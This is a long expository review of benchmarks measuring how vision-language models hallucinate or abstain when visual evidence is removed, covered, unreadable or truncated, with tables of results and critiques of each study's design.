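In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models after removing visual evidence in several ways. Their main benchmark was POPE, which asks yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photo. They first deleted visual tokens at random before the tokens reached the language model. Deleting 75% of them lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about three points.

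But deleting tokens removes less information than it seems to, because each remaining token also carries information about its surroundings, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. Random deletion also leaves tokens from all over the picture. When the researchers blacked out three quarters of the photo before encoding it, the same two models lost 18 points each.

Those 18 points understate the loss, because about half of POPE's questions ask about objects that were never in the photo, and "no" remains correct for these however much of the photo is blacked out. The supplement to *Seeing without Looking* reports the two kinds of question separately. With three quarters of the photo black, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 95% to 58% on objects that were in the original, but only from 99% to 96% on absent ones. Its combined score fell from 97% to 77%.

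### Blacking out or swapping the object itself

For a more precise test, Lan and colleagues used only photos that contained the object the model was asked about. They blacked out the object's exact shape, blacked out the whole rectangle around it, or had an image editor replace it with a different object. The table gives the share of answers that were still "yes".

| Model | Original | Shape blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object swapped |
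|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% | not reported |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

The high rates in the second column are weak evidence of guessing, because a black area shaped like a baseball glove still looks like one. The rectangle removes the outline, and every model answers "yes" less often. Some of the remaining "yes" answers may rest on context, such as a fielder's raised arm, which makes a glove likely even when none is visible, as it would if a real object covered that part of the scene.

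The swap is the strongest of the three tests because the picture shows something else in the object's place, which directly supports answering "no". Qwen3-VL-8B dropped from 84% with the rectangle to 34% with the swap, so its answers do change when the picture contradicts the presence of the expected object. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, dropped only from 71% to 63%. The swap used 117 photos, so these rates have a sampling error of up to nine points either way.

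A model can also give the same answer while being much less sure of it. Lan and colleagues compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. On the original photos, the average log ratio was 4.56, which corresponds to odds of about 96 to 1 for "yes". Blacking out the shape reduced the odds to about 9 to 1, and blacking out the rectangle reduced them to about 3 to 1, though most of the models' answers did not change.

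### Changing the question as well as the picture

Adding an "unknown" option tests whether models say "yes" only because the format forces a choice. With three quarters of the photo blacked out, no model chose "unknown" more than 9% of the time. When the researchers instead mixed the photo with 75% random noise, Gemma-3-12B chose it for 78% of questions and Qwen3-VL-32B for 81%, while four of the other five models stayed at 3% or below. Gemma and Qwen seem to treat noise, but not a blacked-out area, as missing visual information.

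Given a completely black image, six of the seven models almost never said "yes", and most answered "no". The benchmark marks "no" as wrong whenever the original photo contained the object, even though it is an accurate answer about a black image. The models' scores of about 50% therefore understate how well they answered about the input they received.

The models behaved differently when asked to describe the picture. On AMBER, a benchmark of open-ended descriptions, Qwen3-VL-8B named at least one object that wasn't in the original photo in 95.5% of its responses to black images, although it had never claimed to see an object in a black image in the yes/no test. A model can answer "no" to a question such as "Is there a glove?", but a request for a description presupposes that there is something to describe, as did most of the Stanford team's questions about missing images.

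AMBER also undercounts hallucinations on partial images. It compares each description with a list of what the original photo contains, so a correct guess about a blacked-out object isn't counted as a hallucination. Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions of black images still covered 13.4% of the listed content. With three quarters of each photo black, 33.8% of its responses contained a hallucinated object, compared with 32.8% for complete photos, but its true rate of unsupported detail may have risen by more.

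Lan and colleagues also asked models to list the objects in a photo and checked how highly the target's name ranked among possible first tokens. Its median rank was 85 on the original photos and 458 after the swap. They take the low rank on the originals as a sign that models represent the object only weakly. But a list usually starts with another word, so the target could rank low at the first token and still appear later. The drop in rank after the swap is better evidence, and it shows that the picture influences what the model would write.

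### An index of how much the answer moves

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, turned the idea of a shift in probabilities into a score for each question. The Visual Sensitivity Index compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after blurring the region that the question is about. If *p*(*w*) is the probability of token *w* with the original image and *p*′(*w*) its probability with the blurred one, the index is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

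VSI = Σ *p*(*w*) log [*p*(*w*) ÷ *p*′(*w*)], summed over the possible next tokens *w*.

An index of zero means the blur changed nothing, and Zhang calls a sample insensitive if its index is below 0.05. A sample can still count as insensitive when the model becomes noticeably less confident. For example, if the index uses natural logarithms and the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", a fall in the probability of "yes" from 90% to 80% gives an index of about 0.04.

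Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of samples were insensitive to blurring the region that Zhang's software had picked out as relevant. In a sample of 200 questions for Qwen3-VL-8B, 42% were insensitive to blurring that region, but only 6% were insensitive to blurring the whole image. The models were using the images, though often not the selected region.

The blurred region wasn't always needed to answer the question. A blurred bus is usually still recognizable, so a model should keep its answer. Questions about absent objects have no relevant region to blur. Zhang's software was supposed to blur the whole image when it couldn't find the object, but it did so for fewer than 3% of POPE questions. If Zhang's selection has POPE's usual balance of present and absent objects, the software must have marked an unrelated region for most of the absent ones, and a model should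 still answer "no" after that region is blurred.

Different models tended to be insensitive on the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang infers that the models share a tendency to ignore certain images, perhaps because of how developers train their visual encoders. But the correlation could also arise if some questions didn't depend on the blurred region, since that would be true for every model.

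Zhang also tested whether the visual encoder's output contained information about the blur. On 83 insensitive samples, a simple classifier that read this output could tell blurred images from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The model's most likely next token changed on only 2% to 11% of the same samples. The model may not have needed the information about blur, because an encoder can register that a bus is blurry and still represent a bus.

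*Seeing but Not Believing* gives more direct evidence of such a gap. It tracks attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each token, and finds that the deeper layers often attend to the right region even when the answer is wrong.

### Confident errors that do not move

An unchanged answer is more worrying when it is wrong. For each model and benchmark, Zhang took the least sensitive fifth of samples and counted the wrong answers given with above-median confidence. These made up roughly 5% to 15% of that fifth on POPE; 10% to 25% on MMVP, which tests basic visual distinctions; and 25% to 30% for most models on HallusionBench, which includes charts and visual illusions.

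Only 11 samples across the three benchmarks produced such an error in all three models that Zhang compared (Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B). In the six samples that Zhang presents, every model gave its wrong answer a probability above 99%, and the index was below 0.01. The models answered that plainly visible objects were absent, confused basic visual features or gave the wrong colors for shapes.

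A confidence threshold would not catch these errors. The answers stayed the same after blurring, but that doesn't show what caused the errors, and the models may have misperceived the images rather than ignored them. If a model already answers that there is no spoon in the photo, blurring the spoon should not change its answer. Blurring a colored shape leaves most of its color intact.

Low sensitivity does not reliably indicate error. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the fifth of its answers with the lowest sensitivity and on none of the fifth with the highest. On MMVP, it was wrong less often on the least sensitive fifth (15%) than on the most sensitive fifth (25%). The probability that the model assigned to its own answer was the best predictor of errors in 10 of the 18 pairings of model and benchmark.

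A stronger test would first confirm that the altered picture no longer supports the answer. Zhao and colleagues do this when they build unanswerable questions for training. They hide the region that a question depends on and keep the question only if another model classifies the edited picture as insufficient to answer it. They also make the same kinds of edit in irrelevant regions of other pictures, where the original answer still holds, so that a model can't learn to abstain just because a picture has been edited.

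## Tests with covered objects and unreadable text

A partly covered picture can still contain enough information to answer a question about it. If a box hides four cans in a regular grid, the total can be worked out from the visible cans. But when a thumb hides two digits of an ID number, the other digits usually don't help. A good model would fill in the cans but not the digits, so some tests with covered pictures reward filling in and others count it as fabrication.

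### Counting what a cover hides

People routinely perceive partly hidden objects as whole, which is called amodal completion. For example, someone who looks at a chair behind a table sees one chair, not a backrest and two separate legs. Infants can already do this, according to *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

*CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can extend a pattern behind a cover. The researchers placed a black box over some of the objects in 924 photos of regular arrangements, such as rows of bread rolls, and made 1,250 simple images of dots or squares for a more controlled version. They told the models to assume that the pattern continued behind the box, then asked for the total number of objects. The question would have no answer without a pattern, as in the researchers' example of a box over part of a random pile of coins.

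The error for each image is |*y* − *ŷ*| ÷ (*y* + *ŷ*), where *y* is the true count and *ŷ* is the model's answer. These errors are averaged over the images and given as a percentage. GPT-4o counted 16 rolls on a tray of 20, which is an error of 4 ÷ 36, or 11%, although it missed a fifth of the rolls. A response without a definite number counts as a 100% error.

| | Photos, uncovered | Photos, partly covered | Dots and squares, uncovered | Dots and squares, partly covered |
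|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 14.8% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0% | 29.3% | 6.6% | 11.7% |
| Molmo | 25.9% | 32.5% | 8.4% | 17.7% |
| InternVL2 | 26.2% | 32.9% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| People (100 images of each kind) | not tested | 3.8% | not tested | 0.9% |

The models' error on the photos averaged 21% with every object in view and 27% with the box in place, so most of it is not caused by the cover, and the photos mainly test counting. CountGD, a program that counts only visible objects, beat all four models on the 149 covered photos where the researchers could compare them fairly.

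The dots and squares are a better test of inference. The box hides 2.7 of 10 objects on average, so a model that counted only the visible objects, and counted them perfectly, would have an error of roughly 16%. Molmo and InternVL2 had higher errors than that. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL had lower errors, which suggests that they correctly inferred some of the hidden objects.

Pothiraj and colleagues also tested seeing and inferring separately by giving models the positions of objects as text. GPT-4o's error on the covered photos fell from 14.8% to 9.2% when it was given the positions of the visible objects, and to 2.9% when it was given those of the hidden objects as well. GPT-4o therefore had trouble with both seeing and inferring. It also gave certain totals too often, including 8, 9, 10 and 12, which are common groupings and fit neatly into grids. In those cases, it may have relied on a familiar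 number instead of the actual pattern.

GPT-4o's answers sometimes showed which part of the count was a guess. In one example it reported seven dots, "5 visible + 2 estimated behind the black box". The correct total was six, but a user can see how the model reached seven. All four models date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

### Noticing that something is covered

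Liu and colleagues built a broader test, O-Bench, with 4,588 multiple-choice questions about 1,365 images. They started with photos in which an object was fully visible, generated a second object that suited the scene, and pasted it in. The original photo shows what lies behind the pasted object, so they know the correct answer. In some images, the pasted object doesn't overlap the target, so signs of editing don't reveal the answer. *MissingBench-Verified*, the test with erased airplane parts, had no such control.

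The five tasks range from noticing a cover to reasoning about what it hides. The table shows scores for three of the 22 models.

| Task | Guessing | Claude 4 Opus | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this object partly cover that one? | 50% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Is this object partly covered? | 50% | 51.4% | 75.0% | 76.7% | 96.7% |
| Which description fits the complete object? | 25% | 60.1% | 51.1% | 66.3% | 91.3% |
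| Reasoning from the complete object, such as counting a truck's tires | 25% | 41.8% | 37.4% | 51.1% | 84.0% |
| What share of the object is hidden? | 25% | 30.4% | 32.1% | 32.5% | 79.0% |

Three volunteers each answered 500 questions to provide the human scores. Their results on the description and reasoning tasks show that the visible part was usually enough to work out the hidden part. The models' errors on those tasks are therefore mostly failures of inference.

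The second task matters most for hallucination. Many models did little better than chance at recognizing that an object was partly covered, and most of their errors were "no" answers. Most of the open models recognized fewer than half of the covered objects. Liu and colleagues call this an "overly conservative bias", because the models report a cover only when it is obvious. Despite the name, this bias makes the answers riskier to rely on, because a model that treats the visible part of a sign as the whole sign is unlikely to warn that it is guessing about the rest.

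Accuracy on the description task fell from 57% when the cover hid less than a fifth of the object to 37% when it hid 40% or more. Some of this drop may be unavoidable, since a larger cover leaves more possibilities open. Human scores for each level of covering would show how much of the drop is unavoidable, but the study gives only overall human scores.

Reasoning before answering raised overall scores by about five points for each of the three models tested with and without it. Claude 4 Opus improved from 43.5% to 51.4% at recognizing covered objects, which is still close to chance.

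### Views that hide the answer

CAPTURE and O-Bench require an answer to every question, so they can't measure whether a model declines to answer when it can't see enough. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated rooms where the same question can be answered from one view but not from another.

They began with a furnished room and chose a target that was clearly visible and the only object of its kind, such as an ottoman. They then placed another object from the room, such as a cabinet, between the camera and the target. They rendered the scene with and without this object to measure how much of the target remained in view. They classed a target as fully hidden if less than 5% was visible and as partly hidden otherwise. Seven reviewers checked the results and removed about a third of all the scenes, including some from a separate test of perspective.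 For partly hidden targets, they kept only questions that a viewer could still answer.

The questions were about whether the target was visible, where it was relative to another object, which of the two was nearer, and their size or shape. When the target is fully hidden, only the question about visibility can be answered, and the correct response to the others is "Cannot determine". The researchers offered this option and told models to choose it if the image lacked enough evidence.

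Recall and precision measure how well a model abstains. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines to answer, and precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Since 22% of the questions were unanswerable, a model that abstained at random would have a precision of 22%.

The fourth column of the table gives the rate of false abstention, calculated as *r* × (1 − *p*)/*p* × 0.22/0.78, where *r* is recall and *p* is precision.

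| Model | Recall | Precision | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 41.9% | 25% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.4% | 61.8% | 9% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.4% | 50.7% | 14% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 45.5% | 50.4% | 13% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.0% | 45.3% | 14% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 52.5% | 5% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.4% | 62.9% | 1% | 66.2% |
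| InternVL3-8B | 8.3% | 54.0% | 2% | 62.9% |

No model exceeded 55% on both recall and precision. GPT-4o declined the most unanswerable questions, but it also declined a quarter of the answerable ones. The much newer GPT-5.4 declined only about a fifth of the unanswerable questions. Zhang and colleagues see a trade-off in which models abstain more by becoming more cautious about everything. Gemini 3 Flash is a partial exception, since it came second both in recall and in accuracy on answerable questions.

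The models did well on the questions about visibility, so they often recognized that the target was hidden, but they still answered other questions about it. One defence of these answers is that a question about the ottoman implies that there is one. If the cabinet is the only object large enough to hide it, a model could infer that the ottoman is behind the cabinet and therefore to the left of the lamp. But the ottoman could also be outside the frame, and this reasoning would not reveal its size.

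A test of Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without images suggests that the image contributed little to its correct abstentions. On a sample of 150 unanswerable questions, the model chose "Cannot determine" 56.0% of the time with the image and 49.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Even without the image, it gave a definite answer to about half of these questions. The image mainly helped with answerable questions, raising the model's accuracy from 20.0% to 49.1%.

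Prompting GPT-5-mini to assess visibility and viewpoint before answering raised its recall from 8.4% to 30.4% but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2% to 54.7%. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised its recall on a separate set of test rooms from 69.3% to 94.7% and its accuracy on answerable questions from 53.1% to 74.6%. The training and test rooms came from the same simulator, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real photos.

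Models can also misjudge a picture in which nothing is hidden. Zhang and colleagues moved the camera closer to one of two similar objects, making it take up more of the image, and asked which was physically larger. Most models usually chose the one that looked larger. The same thing happened with 35 pairs of real objects, each pair photographed from two positions. On 30 pairs, GPT-5-mini chose whichever object was nearer in each photograph, so at least one of its two answers for each of those pairs must be wrong.

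### Characters that no one can read

The problem is worse with text, because a plausible guess at an ID number or a dose is usually useless. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced KIE-HVQA, a benchmark of 400 test questions about ID cards, receipts, invoices and similar documents. Some of the characters needed for the answers were blurred or covered.

Their rules divide characters into three groups. A model should copy clear characters and damaged ones that a person could still recognize. It should leave a space for any character no one could identify. In their example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly covered "e" and a fully covered "t" and "i". The model should include the "e" but leave spaces for the "t" and "i".

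The example is odd because any reader of English can work out the missing letters. The rule still makes sense for a transcript, which is meant to show what is legible on the page. It also prevents models from filling in missing characters in ID numbers, where the surrounding digits don't help. But the benchmark then counts a sound inference as the same kind of error as a wild guess.

A program scores each answer by its similarity to the correct text. It counts the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, divides that count by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1. It scores clear characters, unclear characters and the final answer separately.

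| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8% | 33.7% | 26.2% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | 22.8% | 36.1% | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9% | 34.6% | 33.5% | 35.0% |
| He and colleagues' model | 55.5% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 58.1% |

The researchers trained their own model from the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on worked examples of reasoning about damaged text, which brought its average to 52.2%. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several answers to each question, a program scored them with the three similarity measures, and training made the above-average answers more likely. The score on unclear characters was 61.3% when the reward included all three measures, but 44.2% when it covered only clear characters.

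He and colleagues describe the trained model's lead of about 28 points over GPT-4o as an improvement in "hallucination-free accuracy", but the scores are hard to interpret that way. GPT-4o scored only 22.8% on clear characters, although it matched the trained model on a standard test of reading text in everyday scenes. It probably lost many points for failing to sort characters into groups in the required way, not for inventing characters. Part of the trained model's lead may reflect familiarity with the format, because its training included this task.

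Some of the training data also came from WildReceipt, a collection of receipts that supplied part of the benchmark. This overlap can't explain the whole gain, since the model's scores on the other two parts, 63.1% and 53.8%, were close to its 58.1% on the receipts. The improvement over the untrained model is also uncertain because the paper gives identical scores in every column for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and at least one row is probably a mistake.

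The labels also have a weakness, because He et al. used models, including GPT and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to decide which damaged characters were still visible. If those models recognized a character less well than people do, a correct reading could count as a hallucination.

### Fluent errors in historical documents

Real damage is less regular than simulated damage. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 optical character recognition (OCR) systems, which convert images of text into text, on 175 pages from an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Most of the pages are typewritten reports that survive as noisy black-and-white scans of microfilm. Historians and human rights investigators use the archive to identify victims, so it is important to get names right.

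The usual measure is the character error rate (CER). It is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the system's transcript into the correct one, divided by the length of the correct one. Vision-language models did best. The general-purpose model Qwen 3.6, with reasoning switched on, had a median CER of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for DocTR, the best traditional OCR program.

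Qwen's mean CER was 11.17%, slightly worse than DocTR's 10.23%. It was also much higher than Qwen's median, which means that most pages were nearly perfect and a few were very bad. For example, if nine pages in ten had a CER of 2%, the rest would have to average about 94%. Some of the failures were easy to spot because models skipped large parts of a page or got stuck repeating the same text, often after a long row of dots.

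A low CER can hide smaller errors. Suppose a model transcribes a page of 2,000 characters and changes "Juan Pérez" to "José Pérez". Three characters are wrong, so the CER is 0.15%. If the model also adds an invented name of 20 characters to a list, the CER rises to 1.15%, still below Qwen's median. The transcript would look excellent by the usual measure, but it would leave out one person and include two who were not on the page.

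Gardella and colleagues found that models replaced the names of people and countries with other names, usually where the print was clearly legible, and added names to lists that were easy to read. The models also wrote plausible words for areas with no recoverable text. Different models produced different words for the same area, which is good evidence that the words did not come from the image.

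The researchers told models not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" where they could not read it. Some of the specialized OCR models did not receive this instruction because they do not accept free-form instructions. The instruction was not enough to stop the other models from inventing text.

Some models also rewrote text that they could read. Qwen corrected "avejas" to "abejas" ("bees") but kept the misspelling "permamentes" (for "permanentes"). Surya, a specialized model, corrected less but tended to turn unclear Spanish words into English ones. Inconsistent correction is a particular problem for historians, who can't tell whether the spelling in the transcript is the typist's or the model's.

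Traditional programs made more errors overall, mostly by misreading characters. A garbled name can make a search fail, as a wrong name can, but it looks wrong and doesn't put another person in the record. Gardella and colleagues chose examples of each kind of error but did not count the errors, so their study does not show how often models invent names.

### Pressure in the wording

The documents in these tests came with neutral requests, but users can be more insistent. *Tone Matters* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how insistence affects fabrication. The team generated 600 images in which the requested detail was missing or unreadable, such as a clock without hands or an access card with blurred text. The set is called Ghost-100 because each category has 100 images.

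Each image came with five prompts of increasing pressure. The first was a neutral question about what was visible. The next three requested the missing detail, assigned it as a task and then required a fixed answer format. The last was a hostile command that forbade the model to refuse. Human annotators decided whether each response invented something, and GPT-4o-mini rated the severity of the invention from 1 to 5. GPT-4o-mini did not see the image, but the researchers told it that the detail was missing.

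All three models tested (MiniCPM-V 2.6, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) fabricated less at some higher levels of pressure, though the drop came at different points and did not always last. In the researchers' illustration with the access card, the model first responds that it can't read the text. Its answers become more confident with each level until the required format leads it to invent a complete card number, but at the hostile level it refuses. The effect of the required format resembles OpenAI's finding that strict output rules made GPT-5.2 more likely to invent answers about missing images.

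Hong and colleagues suggest that hostile wording triggers a model's safety training, while a strict format does not. If so, the refusals at the highest level are not a sign of better grounding, because the model may be reacting to the tone without noticing that the card is unreadable. Sending the same hostile prompts with readable cards would test this, since refusing those would be a false abstention. Ghost-100 has no readable cards, so a model that always refused would get a perfect score.

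*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the set to 800 images in eight categories and tests nine open models. Three categories contain text that is blurred, blank or made of nonsense symbols. Three contain clocks or displays that do not show a valid time. The other two, which are new, contain scenes or postures that suggest an object that isn't there.

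The researchers measured separately how often a model fabricates and how strongly. A rule-based program counted the responses that committed to an unsupported answer, and GPT-4o-mini again rated their confidence and detail from 1 to 5. The two measures often diverged between model families. This matters because a model that frequently offers hedged guesses needs different safeguards from one that occasionally invents a precise card number.

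The kind of question mattered as much as the pressure. Several models almost never claimed that an absent object was present, whatever the wording, but often invented text or times. At the highest level of pressure, most models fabricated a time in nearly every case. Hostile wording doesn't reliably protect against fabrication, although the results for the first three models might have suggested that it does. As with the black images, the form of the question may explain the difference, since asking a model to read the time implies that the image shows one.

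Two features of the design limit these conclusions. In the original five levels, the answer format and the freedom to refuse changed along with the tone of the prompts, although Jiang and colleagues treat tone as the only difference. In an automated check, only 717 of the 800 images strictly met the design requirements. If some of the "unreadable" text in the other 83 is readable, a correct reading of it would count as a fabrication.

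### When filling in is justified

In these cases, the distinction between good inference and fabrication depends on whether the visible part determines the hidden part and whether the model's output labels the hidden part as inferred.

The answer to the first question depends on all the complete pictures that would look the same with the cover in place. If the hidden detail is the same in all of them, the visible part determines it. This often requires an assumption. The visible cans determine the total only if the grid pattern continues behind the box, which Pothiraj and colleagues told the models to assume. On a real shelf, a customer may have taken one of the hidden cans.

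If an ID number has no check digit, a guess at one covered digit is right 10% of the time, and a guess at two is right 1% of the time. Payment card numbers end in a check digit calculated from the others, so if a thumb covers one digit of a 16-digit card number, the other 15 determine it. If it covers two, ten combinations remain. How much can be inferred about hidden text therefore depends on how it relates to the visible text.

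Drugs often have a usual dose, such as 5 mg. A model that fills in that dose when the prescription is smudged will be wrong whenever the doctor chose a different one for a particular patient, which is when reading the prescription matters most.

The second question applies even when the visible part does fix the hidden part. A transcript that gives "Beau[ti]ful", with a note that brackets mark inferred letters, is both complete and honest about the page. When the visible part doesn't fix the hidden part, a marked guess can still help. A pharmacist who reads "the dose is smudged, but 5 mg is usual" knows to call the doctor, while one who reads "5 mg" does not.

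None of these benchmarks tests both questions. CAPTURE scores only the final number, even when the model explains which part it estimated. In the simulated rooms, models have to reply with a single letter, so they can't mark an answer as a guess. Ghost-100's severity score distinguishes hedged guesses from confident ones, but none of its images contains enough information to answer the question. A fuller test would pair readable and unreadable versions of the same documents, include some hidden details that can be deduced from the visible text, and give credit for inferences that the model labels as such.

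## Tests with truncated videos and too few frames

A video that stops early gives no visible sign that something is missing, unlike an image where a box covers some cans or a thumb covers a digit. If a clip ends while a diver is in the air, its last frame looks like any other, and the model has to notice that the clip never shows the diver reaching the water. Dives and recipes also follow a familiar course, so the model can easily fill in the missing part.

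### Videos that stop before the outcome

In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) cut a meaningful action out of a video and present the rest as complete. They tell the model to describe only what is visible, then check whether its summary includes the missing action. That action would normally come next, so a summary that includes it suggests that the model relied on the usual course of events. In related tests, they play videos backwards and insert oddities such as shuffled frames. From results with 12 models, they conclude that learned expectations about events override evidence that the models have registered, and that larger models have the same problem.

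A cut in the middle of a video can leave evidence of what it removed. If the remaining frames show a whole onion and then a chopped one, they support a summary that says someone chopped the onion, but a test that looks for mentions of the removed action would count this as a hallucination. Cutting off the end of the video avoids this problem because it also removes the result.

*MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 11,306 clips and 40,493 questions about human motion, includes a test with truncated clips. For this test, the researchers chose 11 kinds of motion with predictable endings, such as diving, jumping and throwing, and removed every frame from the start of the final step onward. They tested ten small open models, giving each 32 evenly spaced frames per clip.

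The models answered two opposite questions about each clip, complete or truncated: whether the video shows the final step, and whether it shows no one doing that step. A model that always says yes gets one of the two right, so it scores 50%. The models also wrote a free-form description of each truncated clip, and a judge model, backed by manual review, checked whether the description included the missing ending.

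| Model | Complete clips: yes/no answers correct | Truncated clips: yes/no answers correct | Consistent answers to the two questions | Descriptions that invent the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 99.8% | 5.6% | 94.5% | 66.2% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 99.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 36.0% |
| Molmo-2-8B | 98.0% | 12.9% | 85.2% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.3% | 14.0% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.7% | 14.5% | 85.0% | 57.0% |
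| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 95.7% | 19.4% | 82.3% | 52.4% |
| Tarsier2-7B | 98.4% | 30.1% | 78.9% | 5.7% |
| Perception-LM-8B | 83.4% | 37.4% | 63.5% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.1% | 42.3% | 21.9% | 66.8% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 56.9% | 48.7% | 9.1% | 54.0% |

On the truncated clips, the models answered an average of 23% of the yes/no questions correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing. MiniCPM scored highest, but only because it usually gave the same answer to both questions about a clip and so got one of them right. If the consistency figures cover complete and truncated clips equally, the share of truncated clips on which a model got both questions right is at most its accuracy on truncated clips, plus its consistency, minus its accuracy on complete clips. For MiniCPM, this limit is 48.7 + 9.1 − 56.9, or 0.9%. The limit is below 1% for six of the ten models and is highest for Perception-LM,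 at 17.5%.

In free descriptions, the models invented the ending 49% of the time on average, less often than when the question named it. The difference was largest for Tarsier2, which got 70% of the yes/no questions about truncated clips wrong but included the missing ending in only 5.7% of its descriptions. However, a brief description may omit the ending even if the model would have said it was there when asked. Descriptions of the complete clips would show how often each model mentions an ending it can see.

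On Lan and colleagues' black images, Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, inventing objects in its descriptions but not in its yes/no answers. A likely reason is that nothing in a black image suggests a yes answer, while a diver in mid-air makes the entry into the water seem certain.

Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on diving clips stopped at different points, asking whether the video showed the diver entering the water. The entry comes near the end of a dive, so the correct answer was always no. The model correctly answered no 81% of the time when the clip stopped a tenth of the way through, 45% at two tenths, 14% at three tenths and 0.1% at the halfway point. The more of the dive the clip showed, the more likely the model was to claim that it showed the entry. Once a diver has left the board, entry into the water is a safe prediction, but answering yes is still wrong because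 the clip doesn't show it.

Another part of the benchmark uses household activities, where the next action is much less certain. The researchers cut the videos to remove an action that often comes just before or after another one. The ten models averaged 31% on the yes/no questions, slightly better than on the truncated sports clips. Qwen3-VL-8B did worse when the two actions go together more often, falling from 41% for the weakest associations to 18% for the strongest. In the strongest group, the removed action accompanied the other one only 26% to 34% of the time in the source data, but when asked directly, the model said 71% of the time that the video showed it.

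### Frames that do not settle the order

A model can also miss the decisive moment of a complete video, because software passes it only a sample of the frames. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvOrderBench*, tested models on such samples by asking which of two actions came first. In one example, the first frames show a lamp that is off and a closed notebook, and the last frames show the lamp on and the notebook open. These frames show that both actions happened but not which came first, so the correct answer is "unclear". Qwen3-VL-32B answered that the lamp was turned on first, but the missing frames show that the notebook was opened first.

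The benchmark has 579 episodes of people handling objects. For each one, the researchers chose four sets of frames:

- four frames that include the decisive moment;
- four frames that leave it out;
- the second set plus two decisive frames;
- the second set plus two frames that do not settle the order.

Comparing sets of the same size shows whether a model responds to the evidence or just to the number of frames. Claude drafted the questions and labels, and at least two people checked each item. The prompt included a warning that either action might not have occurred and an instruction to answer "unclear" unless the images showed which action came first.

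The table shows how often models gave the correct order when the frames were enough to determine it, and how often they abstained when the frames were not enough. "Thinking" marks open models that ran with reasoning on. The three closed models also used reasoning.

| Model | Correct order | Abstained: neither action shown | Abstained: one shown | Abstained: both shown, order unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
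| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7% | 99.5% | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.0% | 99.8% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8% | 98.2% | 91.5% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking | 95.0% | 91.5% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.0% | 91.0% | 50.8% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 93.3% | 79.6% | 52.1% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.6% | 74.4% | 6.5% | 24.4% |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9% | 50.0% | 1.5% | 16.6% |
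| Gemma 4 12B | 56.6% | 86.8% | 64.8% | 61.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 81.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A model that orders events accurately may still fail to abstain when it should. MiniCPM-V4.7 was almost as accurate as the closed models when the frames were enough to determine the order, but it rarely abstained when they were not. Gemma 4 abstained much more often, but it also answered "unclear" on 31% of the inputs where the order could be determined.

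The last three columns are not directly comparable because they involve different kinds of action. Lifting or touching an object usually leaves no trace, so a few frames can easily miss it, whereas a lamp stays lit after someone switches it on. To control for this, Feng and colleagues made 1,053 more four-frame inputs from 400 of the episodes. They kept each question the same and changed only which actions the frames showed. In some inputs, they replaced one frame so that the four frames showed one action instead of neither. In others, they chose frames from a stretch of video that ended before either action or included only one. One person reviewed the labels for these inputs.
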